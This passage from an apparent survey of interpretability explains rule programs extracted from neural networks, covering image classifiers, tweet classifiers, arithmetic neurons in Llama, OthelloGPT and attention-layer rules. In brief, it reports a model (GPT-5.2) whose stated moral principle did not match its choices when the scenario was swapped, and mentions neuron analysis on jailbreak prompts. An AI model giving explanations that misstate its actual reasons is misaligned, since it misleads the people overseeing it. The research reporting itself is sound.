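| Predicted on/off values, rule | 60 | 45 | 91.5% | 0.54 |
| The same with shuffled explanations | 10 | 95 | 81.5% | −0.01 |

The fitted readout is a small model that learns to predict the filter's verdict from the exact activations of the chosen neurons. It disagrees with the filter on 20 messages, most likely because the author left out neurons that matter for them. Binarising the activations and replacing the readout with the rule adds another 20 disagreements. Using predicted activations instead of exact ones adds 45 more, which come from the explanations and the simulator. The author should therefore work on the explanations first. Adding neurons could remove at most about 20 disagreements, and each new neuron would need an explanation.

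These gaps are net figures, because a simulator's mistake sometimes cancels a mistake in the rule. The 45, for example, might be 55 new disagreements minus 10 that disappeared. Reading the individual messages shows how many disagreements appeared and disappeared, and whether the errors share a cause, such as sarcasm.

The first gap is only as informative as the readout. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this step into a score for a set of concepts, each of which is a direction in a layer's activations:

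completeness = (accuracy from the chosen concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

They illustrate it with a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, someone who knows all but one of them can only guess, so the score is 0. Knowing the last one raises it to 1. A weighted sum would fail here even if it included every concept, and the author would wrongly blame omitted neurons. Yeh and colleagues therefore fit a small neural network and feed its output into the remaining layers of the original. But a flexible readout can exploit information that the network ignores. For example, in the small filter, it could infer thanks from n4, the high-rating neuron, if the two always occur together.

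When the second gap is large, the author can look for neurons that don't fit two levels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a test on language models with few connections that replaced each unit's activation with one of two values and measured the loss. Some units seemed understandable but not binary. One had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Such a unit needs two thresholds and two predicates, like those for faint and strong thanks in the filter.

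Paulo and Belrose made a similar comparison for a small language model, using loss. Replacing one feed-forward layer with a transcoder raised the loss to what it had been a quarter of the way through training. Predicting all the transcoder's latents from their explanations raised it to what it had been 10% to 15% of the way through, about as bad as replacing the layer's output with zeros.

### Inputs unlike those used to build the program

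All these scores apply to messages like those in the test set. If the shop starts selling furniture or receiving complaints by chat instead of email, the old fidelity figure may no longer apply.

A program can predict a network's output well on familiar inputs and fail on new kinds of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Every training sequence either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out sequences of this kind. The researchers then tested them on sequences such as "))((", where the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong. Some models accepted these sequences, some rejected them, and a few went by the first bracket alone. A one-line program that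 compares the two counts would therefore match every model's output on at least 99% of the familiar sequences, but would match a model that checks nesting on close to 0% of the new ones.

A simplified program can also perform worse or better than the network on new inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tested a small model that predicts closing brackets. After the researchers reduced part of its attention mechanism to four dimensions, it still gave nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from training. On unseen structures, the simplified copy deviated considerably from the original, which remained almost perfect. A different simplification, which made the model attend to only one token, slightly outperformed the original on deeper nesting. In a model that completes Java code, simplified copies matched the original less well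 on other programming languages, especially when the next characters repeated a name from earlier in the function.

A network can be more accurate than its simplified copy on one group of inputs and less accurate on another, even when fidelity is the same on both, so an auditor could not tell from fidelity alone which is more accurate. Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80% of homes by income, and again fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's output both on these homes and on the highest-income tenth, but only 29% on the lowest-income tenth. For the middle group, the formula's typical error on real prices was 0.72, against 0.52 for the network. For the highest-income group, it was 0.84, against 0.93 for the network.

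The author can test the program on messages that separate things that usually occur together, such as one that gives thanks but has a one-star rating, and report fidelity separately for each new kind of message.

### Helping an observer predict

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by prediction, meaning that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the model's reasoning process instead. An explanation can be faithful in one sense but not the other. For example, Li and colleagues found attention heads whose behaviour on familiar sequences usually predicted that a model would check nesting on new ones. Switching off some of these heads made the model check nesting more, so those heads were suppressing the nesting check they predicted.

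Mayne and colleagues studied the explanations that language models give for their own answers. An observer, which is another language model, sees a question such as whether a patient has heart disease, the first model's answer, and a second patient who differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

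gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who improves from 70% to 80% has a gain of one third, because 10 of the possible 30 percentage points were gained. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Most of the gain did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. For the strongest models in each family, explanations by a different model that had given the same answer produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations.

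The shop could run this test by showing staff the filter's verdict on one message and asking them to predict its verdict on a similar one, with and without the program. The choice of pairs matters. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one feature at a time can't reveal how features interact, that random edits produce unnatural inputs, and that distant inputs test the observer's general knowledge. They also note that inconsistent answers from the model limit the observer's score. For one model, even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78%. It is therefore worth measuring how often a network gives the same output for the same input before judging a program by its wrong predictions.

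Explanations that improve predictions on average can still mislead in individual cases. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

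## Rule programs extracted from image classifiers

Image classifiers suit rule programs because they choose from a fixed list of classes, and the kernels in their last convolutional layer often respond to recognisable objects. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) replaces everything after that layer with a list of rules about which kernels are active.

### The NeSyFOLD pipeline

They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, to classify photographs of rooms, roads and traffic signs. Its last convolutional layer has 512 kernels, and each kernel gives a grid of activations for every image. NeSyFOLD reduces a grid to one number by squaring the activations, adding them up and taking the square root. A kernel counts as active on an image when this number exceeds

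threshold = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the kernel's numbers over all training images. A kernel with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 gets a threshold of 8.8, so it probably counts as active on more than half of the images. The formula ignores the classes, so nothing ensures that a threshold separates one class from the others.

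The result is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for every training image and a column for every kernel. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules with exceptions from this table. Suppose the training set has 100 bathrooms and 200 other rooms, and kernel 20 is active on 80 of the bathrooms and 6 of the others. To learn a rule for bathrooms, FOLD-SE-M adds conditions until the ratio of other rooms to bathrooms among the images the rule matches is within a set limit. If the limit is 0.1, "kernel 20 is active" needs no further conditions, since 6/80 = 0.075.

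The learner then swaps the roles and looks for a rule that covers the 6 wrong images and avoids the 80 bathrooms. If kernel 7 is active on 5 of the 6 and on none of the bathrooms, the rule becomes "bathroom if kernel 20 is active, unless kernel 7 is active". Further rules cover the remaining 20 bathrooms. A second setting fixes the minimum number of images a rule must cover, which stops the learner from writing a rule for every unusual image.

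The rules still refer to kernels by number. To name a kernel, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that activate it most, keeps the region of each where the kernel is active, and compares that region with a map in which people have labelled every pixel. It scores each concept by the share of the region's pixels that show it, adds up the scores over the ten images, and rescales them. The kernel's name combines the highest-scoring concept with any others that score within a chosen margin of it. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer, and a margin of 0.1, the name is "cabinets1 door1". The numbers in the name distinguish kernels that share a concept.

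The paper calls this score intersection over union, but it divides the intersection by the kernel's active region alone. The score therefore does not penalise a concept for being too broad. A wall that fills the whole photograph could score as well as a picture frame that exactly matches the region.

A finished rule looks like this:

`target(X, 'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).`

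The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Image X is a bathroom if the bed kernel is inactive, the bathtub kernel is active, and exception 1 does not apply. Another rule defines exception 1.

The convolutional layers process a new photograph as before, and the rules take the on/off values of the last convolutional layer as input. An interpreter checks the rules in order and returns the class of the first one that applies. It can also print the conditions that led to the answer.

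### Reading a complete rule set

The order of the rules changes their meaning. The following set, for photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, comes from *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, which uses the same rule learner and naming algorithm on a different kind of network:

1. bedroom if `bed1`
2. bathroom if not `water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1`
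3. kitchen if `refrigerator2`

The rules classify a picture as a bedroom if the bed neuron is active. If the bed neuron is inactive, they classify the picture as a bathroom when the neuron named after four kitchen objects is also inactive, and as a kitchen when that neuron and a second refrigerator neuron are both active.

These three rules are right on 99% of test images. None of them mentions a bath, a sink or a toilet, because the program identifies bathrooms by elimination. It would classify a photograph of a forest as a bathroom if the forest activated neither of the first two neurons. If the kitchen neuron is active while the other two are not, no rule applies. An auditor can see all this by reading three lines, which is the main attraction of such programs.

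### ERIC and chains of rules

NeSyFOLD improved on ERIC, which Townsend and colleagues built in 2020 to extract rules from several convolutional layers of a trained network. ERIC counts a kernel as active when the sum of its activations' absolute values is above the average of that sum over the training images. It then learns a decision tree for each class, which gives rules over the last layer's kernels. To include the previous layer, ERIC learns another tree for each of those kernels, which predicts whether the kernel is active from the kernels in the previous layer. It repeats this step back to a layer the user chooses. To classify a new image, the program takes only that layer's on/off values from the network, then infers the states of all later kernels and finally the class.

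The researchers tested ERIC on VGG16 networks that each distinguished three of five scenes: desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. Across the ten possible combinations, rules over the last layer alone had a test accuracy 9.5 points lower than the network's on average. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 90.3%, with 25 rules and 127 conditions. For driveways, forest roads and streets, it fell from 90.9% to 69.6%. The architecture and settings stayed the same, so the loss depended heavily on which scenes the network had to distinguish.

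Townsend and colleagues named each kernel by hand, based on the ten images that activated it most. One rule is "crowd and not grass → street". People stand on grassless ground in many other places, but the network was trained on only three kinds of scene. Another rule is "grass and no trees → desert", where "no trees" means that three tree kernels are inactive. It explains why the network, like the program, misclassified a forest road with few trees and some grass beside it as a desert road.

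The researchers first learned rules that went straight from a single earlier layer to the classes. Accuracy and fidelity generally fell as they moved back from layer 13 towards layer 8, because earlier kernels distinguish the scenes less well and the rules lose whatever the later layers would have computed from the kernels' exact activations. Layer 10 was an exception. It is followed by a pooling step, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area, and the researchers suggest that pooling before thresholding helps.

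Chaining layers adds further errors and makes the program much longer. The best program above uses 127 conditions for three classes, or about 42 per class, and about 33 kernels. If each of those kernels needed as many conditions as a class, one extra layer would add roughly 1,400 conditions. Townsend and colleagues limited this growth by making the trees stop splitting sooner, but it remained exponential. NeSyFOLD avoids both problems by using only the last convolutional layer, but it leaves the earlier layers unexplained.

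### What the rules lose

In this table, size means the total number of conditions across all rules. The last column shows NeSyFOLD's results on networks trained for 50 more passes over the data with Elite BackProp, a method that rewards a few strongly responding kernels for each class and penalises the others.

| Task | Network's accuracy | ERIC: fidelity, accuracy, size | NeSyFOLD: fidelity, accuracy, size | NeSyFOLD after Elite BackProp |
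|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 93%, 92%, 28 | 93%, 92%, 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 82%, 81%, 118 | 85%, 84%, 49 | 87%, 86%, 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 65%, 63%, 171 | 67%, 64%, 131 | 70%, 67%, 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 39%, 36%, 208 | 46%, 42%, 131 | 49%, 44%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

NeSyFOLD improves on ERIC most clearly by producing shorter programs. Padalkar and colleagues report an average fidelity of 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC, but only NeSyFOLD's average includes the two road tasks, for which ERIC's fidelity is unpublished. On the five tasks in the table, NeSyFOLD averages 73% and ERIC 70%.

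The comparison also involves different networks, because ERIC's code is proprietary and its figures come from its developers' papers. NeSyFOLD's rules were 79% accurate at classifying images of desert roads, driveways and highways, and ERIC's were 75% accurate. But NeSyFOLD's network was 89% accurate and ERIC's was 84%, so NeSyFOLD's rules lost slightly more accuracy relative to their network. NeSyFOLD's rules had 60 conditions, compared with 176 for ERIC's.

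Both systems do much worse with more classes, even after correcting for chance agreement. Assuming the network's answers are spread evenly over the classes, NeSyFOLD's kappa drops from about 0.86 with two kinds of room to 0.59 with five and 0.40 with ten. Padalkar and colleagues think this is because more classes need more kernels, so thresholding loses more information. The ten-room network was also weak to begin with, and they learned its rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which it was most confident.

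Another way to shorten the rules is to merge predicates. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) extends NeSyFOLD by grouping kernels with similar activation grids before thresholding.

The length of a rule set matters because people find longer ones harder to understand, according to the NeSyFOLD paper, which cites a 2019 experiment with human participants. But length is only a proxy for how easy the rules are to understand, since a single rule that works by elimination can be more confusing than two that specify what they detect. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants among the 273 they reviewed.

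### Training the network to suit the rules

Elite BackProp reduces the number of kernels that matter but does not push their outputs towards 0 or 1. Padalkar and colleagues' 2025 sparse-filter method ("filter" is another word for kernel) does both. It selects a few kernels for each class, either those with the highest total activation on the class's images or a random set. It then subtracts each kernel's threshold from its single number and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The training penalty grows with the distance between this value and its target, which is 1 on images of the kernel's class and 0 on all others.

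For example, a kernel whose number is 2 above its threshold gets a value of 0.88. The penalty is −ln(0.88) = 0.13 if the image belongs to the kernel's class, and −ln(0.12) = 2.1 if it doesn't. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual classification error. After training, NeSyFOLD rounds the values to 0 or 1 and learns the rules as before.

On average, accuracy was 9% higher than with Elite BackProp and the rule sets were 53% smaller. NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp averaged 78% accuracy with 36 conditions, so this would mean about 87% with 17 conditions. The original networks average 90%. The improvement doesn't prove that thresholding caused most of the earlier loss of accuracy, because the training also concentrates each class in a few kernels, which makes the class easier to capture with short rules.

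Vision transformers need a different approach because their relevant layers have no kernels. They cut an image into patches, and every layer can mix information from all of them. NeSyViT, the system behind the three-rule set above, replaces the usual classifier with a layer of 128 neurons that receives the transformer's summary vector for the whole image. The training objective has three parts. The first makes images of the same class produce similar activation patterns and images of different classes produce dissimilar ones, the second pushes each activation towards 0 or 1, and the third keeps most neurons near 0.

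The rules over this layer were 98% accurate on average, against 92.9% for a standard transformer. They raised accuracy from 76% to 94% on ten kinds of room, using 14 conditions, but lowered it from 99% to 98% on 43 traffic signs, using 51. The rule programs averaged about 12 conditions. The gain probably comes from the new training objective, since a list of yes-or-no rules can hardly extract more information than a weighted sum of the same layer. Training a transformer with that objective and an ordinary classifier would show whether it does, but the paper compares the rules only with the standard model.

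The paper also contrasts NeSyViT's gain of 5.14 points with an average loss of 10.14 points for NeSyFOLD. That loss appears too small, because in all seven tasks the listed figure equals the fidelity of NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp minus the original network's accuracy. Using the program's accuracy instead gives an average loss of 12.3 points, so NeSyViT's improvement over NeSyFOLD is larger than the paper states.

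### The rules may describe a different network

With any of these training methods, the extracted rules explain a network that behaves differently from the original. On ten kinds of room, for example, NeSyViT's rules are right on 94% of images and the standard transformer on 76%, so the two disagree on at least 18%. The rules' fidelity to the standard transformer is therefore at most 82% and could be much lower. The NeSyViT paper doesn't report fidelity. NeSyFOLD's paper reports fidelity for networks retrained with Elite BackProp but not those networks' accuracy, so a reader can't tell how much the extra training changed them.

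The best defense of retraining is that the retrained model can replace the original. Once the rules make the decisions, the program is the classifier, so it cannot misrepresent the final step. The NeSyViT paper presents its rules as a decision layer, not as an explanation added afterwards. Stan and colleagues recommend rule extraction for people who need reasons without retraining the model, and hybrid designs where the system itself must produce a record of its reasoning.

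Retraining helps a developer who can replace the model, but an auditor is left with the programs extracted without retraining, which agreed with the network less than half the time on ten kinds of room. The auditor could also retrain a copy and measure how often its rules agree with the original network. The published accuracy figures are no substitute for that measurement.

Chan and colleagues avoid retraining by keeping the network frozen and learning clauses for each neuron in its last hidden layer. Their method applies only to networks whose output layer already works with signs. The program has 50 clauses for each of 256 neurons, or 12,800 in total, which is far too many to read as a whole. The clauses describe the brightness of individual pixels, so the neurons don't need names.

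### The names play no part in the predictions

In NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT, the truth of `bathtub(X)` depends only on whether the kernel is above its threshold. Renaming the kernel "aeroplane" would not change any prediction, so the accuracy and fidelity figures in this section measure how well the thresholds and rules work, not whether the explanations are correct.

NeSyViT shows that rules can be accurate even when the neuron names in them are wrong. The three-rule program was 99% accurate, but only its bed neuron responded consistently to the concept it was named for. The other two responded to mixtures of features without a clear concept. The paper attributes the poor names partly to the naming algorithm, which comes from NeSyFOLD and was designed for kernels that respond to a particular part of an image. In a transformer, one neuron can draw on many parts at once.

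Even for ordinary kernels, a name based on the ten images with the strongest activations may not fit the images with weaker activations that also make the predicate true. If the threshold is below the mean, those images may be most of the dataset.

Padalkar and colleagues checked the kernel names by hand. For test images that NeSyFOLD classified correctly, they looked at the active kernels in the rule that applied, and counted a name as right if at least one of its concepts was visible in the kernel's active region. More names were right as the margin grew, but the names also contained more concepts, which gave them more chances of being right. The check also leaves out inactive kernels, so it could not test a rule like the one for bathrooms above, which depends entirely on two neurons being off. Kernels trained with Elite BackProp matched their names more often, with fewer concepts per name,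 which is better evidence that sparse training makes kernels easier to describe.

Townsend and colleagues reply that the labels matter less than the fact that each kernel picks out a distinct group of images. Some kernels may also detect regularities that people have no word for. They gave the name "TreesMisc" to a kernel that responded to forest images showing cars, a lake or planks of wood. This is a fair defence of the rules as a description of which kernels matter, but it doesn't help someone predict the program's answer from a photograph, which requires knowing what activates each kernel.

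Wrong kernel names do the most harm when people use them to write new rules. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a network could recognise beaches without retraining if someone added the rule "beach if sand and water". This works only if the sand kernel also responds to sand on beaches, not just to sand in the desert road images it learned from.

Short rule sets make it practical to inspect the neurons' names. NeSyViT's programs refer to about ten neurons on average, so a person can look at the images that activate each one and correct its label. NeSyFOLD's developers suggest producing the labelled maps with a segmentation model, which would need to process only the ten images that activate each kernel most strongly. NeSyViT's developers plan to have multimodal models such as GPT-4o name the neurons, which would remove the need for labelled pixels. This would allow names not on any fixed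 list, but a model that sees only the most strongly activating images would have the same bias towards them.

Whoever supplies the names, a direct way to test them is to have a simulator predict the on/off values from the names, run the rules on those predictions, and compare the rules' fidelity with their fidelity on the real values.

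## Programs from the neurons of language models

Some language models only classify text, and researchers can extract rules from these much as they do from image classifiers. For models that write text, researchers have mostly taken one narrow task at a time, such as subtraction, and worked out what single neurons contribute to it.

### NEUROLOGIC on tables and tweets

Geng and colleagues first tested NEUROLOGIC on four small datasets in which each input is a row of numbers. In XOR, the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. MB-ER and MB-HIST concern breast tumours and have about 1,000 measurements per patient. In MAGIC, the task is to separate gamma rays from background particles in telescope data. The program is a short OR of ANDs over the neurons with the highest purity in the last hidden layer. Each neuron's explanation is a separate decision tree that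 predicts from the input numbers whether the neuron is active.

The table below compares NEUROLOGIC with three other methods. C5.0 learns rules directly from the inputs. ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN extract rules for each layer and substitute them into one another until the rules refer only to the inputs. Each cell gives fidelity, the number of ANDs and the run time.

| Dataset | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NEUROLOGIC |
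|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 1, 0.1 s | 91.4%, 87, 6 s | 92.4%, 4, 9 s | 90.3%, 11, 1 s |
| MB-ER | 89.3%, 22, 20 s | 94.7%, 48, 124 s | 94.7%, 6, 463 s | 92.7%, 6, 6 s |
| MB-HIST | 89.3%, 13, 16 s | 89.4%, 30, 175 s | 89.1%, 5, 285 s | 92.0%, 4, 2 s |
| MAGIC | 85.4%, 58, 2 s | 87.4%, 392, 240 s | 91.5%, 7, 45 s | 90.8%, 6, 17 s |

NEUROLOGIC's closest rival is CGXPLAIN, whose programs matched the network's predictions slightly more often on three of the four datasets and had about as many AND clauses, or fewer. NEUROLOGIC's main advantage is speed, because it skips the substitution between layers. Its AND clauses were also shorter, with 3 to 7 conditions on average against 10 to 28. If these counts cover only the rules over neurons, though, a reader also has to read the tree that explains each neuron.

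MB-HIST, the one dataset on which NEUROLOGIC had the highest fidelity, is the least informative. Only 8.7% of its tumours belong to the rarer type, so a program that always answers with the common type would be right 91.3% of the time, compared with 90.7% for NEUROLOGIC's program. Unless the network predicts the rare type much more often than it occurs, NEUROLOGIC's fidelity of 92.0% is hardly better than that of a constant answer.

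The larger test was the tweet classifier, DistilBERT, which has six layers and 66 million parameters. Geng and colleagues extracted a separate program from each layer. The last column lists the words that mattered most to the main AND for sadness.

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | ANDs | Conditions in total | Leading words for sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 | 1,047 | the, I, of, when |
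| 2 | 43.7% | 226 | 969 | I, user, a, is |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 | 1,422 | it, you, so, but |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 | 1,130 | sad, in, the, think |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 | 694 | sad, depression, me, at |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 | 537 | sad, lost, depression, sadness |

The later programs are shorter and more accurate, and they use the words a person would expect. The last program is as accurate as the model, but the two could disagree on up to 39% of tweets if they make mistakes on different ones.

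To find the words, Geng and colleagues mask one word of a tweet at a time and run the model again. If a predicate changes from true to false, they count the word as a cause. They record the word's position using the first pattern that fits: a hashtag, the first or last fifth of the sentence, before or after the subject or main verb, or anywhere. Each pair of word and position scores higher if masking the word often makes the predicate false, and lower if the word is common across all tweets. A typical explanation is "sad, at the end".

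The explanations alone make a much weaker program than the neurons do. The word rules detected sad tweets with an F1-score of 0.499. A rule would score 0.5 if it found half of the sad tweets and half of the tweets it flagged were sad. EmoLex, a generic published word list, scored 0.297 when any tweet containing one of its sadness words was labeled sad. The word rules did better than that, but they seem to miss much of what the neurons respond to.

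Masking one word at a time may be part of the reason. If a tweet contains both "laughter" and "hilarious", a joy neuron can stay on when either one is masked, so neither counts as a cause. For the five last-layer neurons with the highest purity, all joy neurons, masking a listed word switched the neuron off in only one to three tweets. Masking pairs of words would catch some of these cases but would require many more runs.

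### Arithmetic as a sum of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =" by adding up the effects of many neurons, each of which follows a simple rule and favours a whole group of answers. A separate rule for each answer would be impractical, since there are about a thousand possible answers.

One of these neurons is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, a third does the same for numbers from 140 to 165, and each adds one point. The correct answer, 158, is the only number that gets three points, while 148, 160 and 168 get two each. No neuron computes the subtraction, and the answer comes from what the terms used for aggregation call a weighted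 sum, with one total for each possible answer.

The researchers first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward layers from the middle of the model onwards produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of those 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to compute the answers. Each operator had its own set of 3,200 neurons, and about 45% of each set mattered for that operator alone.

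They then sorted the neurons into types, such as "the first number lies in a certain range", "the result lies in a certain range" and "the first number is even". To test whether a neuron fits a type, they multiplied its activation on each prompt by how much it raises the score of the correct answer. They then compared the prompts where this product was largest with the prompts that the type covers. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they counted the neuron as an example of the type. This classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. A neuron has many chances to match because there are many candidate types, so the 91% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of unimportant neurons that pass the same test.

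Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass on a property of that number for later layers to use, rather than favouring particular answers. A program that treats every neuron as directly promoting an answer would misrepresent these neurons.

The ablations support this classification of neurons into types. Setting all the neurons of one type to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts that type covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other prompts. The drop was only partial because each prompt relies on several types. In the example, two neurons still rule out most wrong answers without the third. Some neurons also fail to fire on prompts that fit their type. When the researchers removed neurons whose types fit a given prompt, accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose types did not fit. In another model,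 Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons of fitting types per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same held at every stage of training they checked, so the rules do not seem to have replaced some earlier method.

The rules are less useful for predicting mistakes. Prompts that the model got wrong had, on average, slightly more matching neurons than prompts it got right, but the total push towards the correct answer was a little smaller. An auditor who only counted the rules that apply to a prompt would therefore not predict the error. Nikankin and colleagues tested their account by removing neurons. They did not compute answers from the rule types alone, so the account has no fidelity score as a program.

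Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) automated a similar analysis in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. Nikankin and colleagues had chosen the types by hand. In the newer system, MechaRule, a language model compares prompts that the studied model gets right with prompts it gets wrong, and proposes predicates such as "first operand divisible by 3" or "result in [175, 200]". A rule learner combines the best of these with a few hand-written ones. MechaRule then searches for important neurons by ablating groups of them. It drops groups whose effect is too small and splits the rest. Compared with exhaustive searches, MechaRule found 97% of the neurons with the largest effects using about 2% of the computation.

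MechaRule gives each neuron it finds a rule that predicts when removing the neuron will change whether the model succeeds, not when the neuron is active. The researchers scored the rules with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Across arithmetic and jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) on three models, 399 of 1,749 neurons had a rule that scored at least 0.70 on new cases. Most of the neurons therefore lack a good short description of when they matter, even though removing all of them together eliminated at least 97.6% of the correct answers or successful jailbreaks.

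MechaRule uses "neurons" to mean the numbers in a feed-forward layer's output vector. Circuits built from these numbers tend to be much larger than circuits built from the layer's actual neurons, so the low share of good rules may be partly due to this choice of unit.

### Board rules in OthelloGPT

Board games make it easier to check a rule because all the facts of the game are known. OthelloGPT is a 25-million-parameter model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of random legal moves. In Othello, a new piece captures any straight line of the opponent's pieces that lies between it and another piece of the same player. The model's input contains only the moves, but it builds an internal record of which squares are empty and which hold its own or the opponent's pieces.

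*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended 2024 work that found simple rules in single neurons of the model. One neuron follows the rule "if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule doesn't take into account who owned the pieces on B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it. The earlier work also found neurons in later layers that detect a pattern on the board that makes a particular move legal, and concluded that, as with arithmetic, many partial rules together produce the answer.

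To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to every feed-forward neuron. Each tree's inputs are the state of each square, the latest move and the pieces it captured, and a path can contain at most four conditions. They then split the tree's predicted activations into high and low, and wrote the paths that lead to a high one as an OR of ANDs. They also simplified the conditions, for example replacing "not the opponent's and not empty" with "mine".

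In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They did better than weighted sums and RIPPER, a standard rule learner. The other neurons may depend on more than four conditions, on quantities that vary by degree, or on patterns spread over many neurons. The model still picked legal moves with high accuracy when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with their trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

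They also tested whether the rules identify the right neurons for a particular pattern. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and removed the neurons whose formulas match the first. On the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's score fell by 1.85 when only the first pattern made it legal, and by 0.68 when only the other did. The move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% in the controls. But in about two thirds of positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the formulas missed other ways the model recognises the pattern.

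Other work on the model suggests that rules for single neurons give an incomplete account of it. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which grew out of a bachelor's thesis, describes how the attention layers copy the colour of each piece from previous moves. It also proposes a theory of how the feed-forward layers work out which pieces change colour, finds that the theory fails, and takes this as mild evidence against single neurons carrying out readable rules. In some layers, rules may fit sparse latents better than neurons. Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis on a model of 6×6 Othello, fitted decision trees to the latents of transcoders. In the first layer, 58.1% of the latents had a tree with an F1-score above 0.99.

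### Rules across an attention layer

Formulas for feed-forward neurons describe what happens at one token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a program over text must express this too. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for sparse latents they had trained on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small.

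An attention head compares each token with itself and every earlier token. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to take a weighted sum of information from those tokens. Friedman and colleagues derive three kinds of rule from this computation.

A skip-gram rule activates a latent when one item appears anywhere before another. For example, one latent in the first layer is active on "then" if "If" occurred earlier. Another rule favours "English" as the next word after "speaks" if a Canadian city appeared earlier.

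An absence rule suppresses the latent when a distracting item appears. For example, one first-layer latent is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter", which takes attention away from "://". Suppose "com" gives 0.6 of its attention to "://", and "://" adds 1 to the latent per unit of attention, so the activation is 0.6. If "twitter" takes half of all the attention, the share left for "://" falls to 0.3, and the activation halves even if "twitter" itself contributes almost nothing.

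A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. For example, Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer latent whose activation tends to rise with the number of times "games" has appeared. A plain OR of skip-grams cannot express this, because it becomes true at the first occurrence and later ones don't change it.

The paper's automatic method covers only the skip-gram rules in full. GPT-2's input dictionary has 24,576 latents, so there are about 600 million possible pairs of earlier and current latents. For each output latent, the method keeps the 100 earlier latents that raise its activation most and, for each of those, the 100 current latents that attend to it most. It ranks these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two weights or by using gradients on a small set of texts. It then joins the best pairs with OR.

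About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most latents well. Adding rules raised recall. Ranking the rules by gradients reached a given recall with fewer rules than ranking them by weights, but at lower precision. Latents in later layers needed more rules and still had lower F1 scores. One reason may be that the sparse latents the method starts from are a poor basis for describing those layers.

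These scores come from test sets in which the latent was active on half of the passages, and Friedman and colleagues warn that such tests favour recall. A long OR would probably be much less precise on ordinary text, where a latent is rarely active and the false alarms add up.

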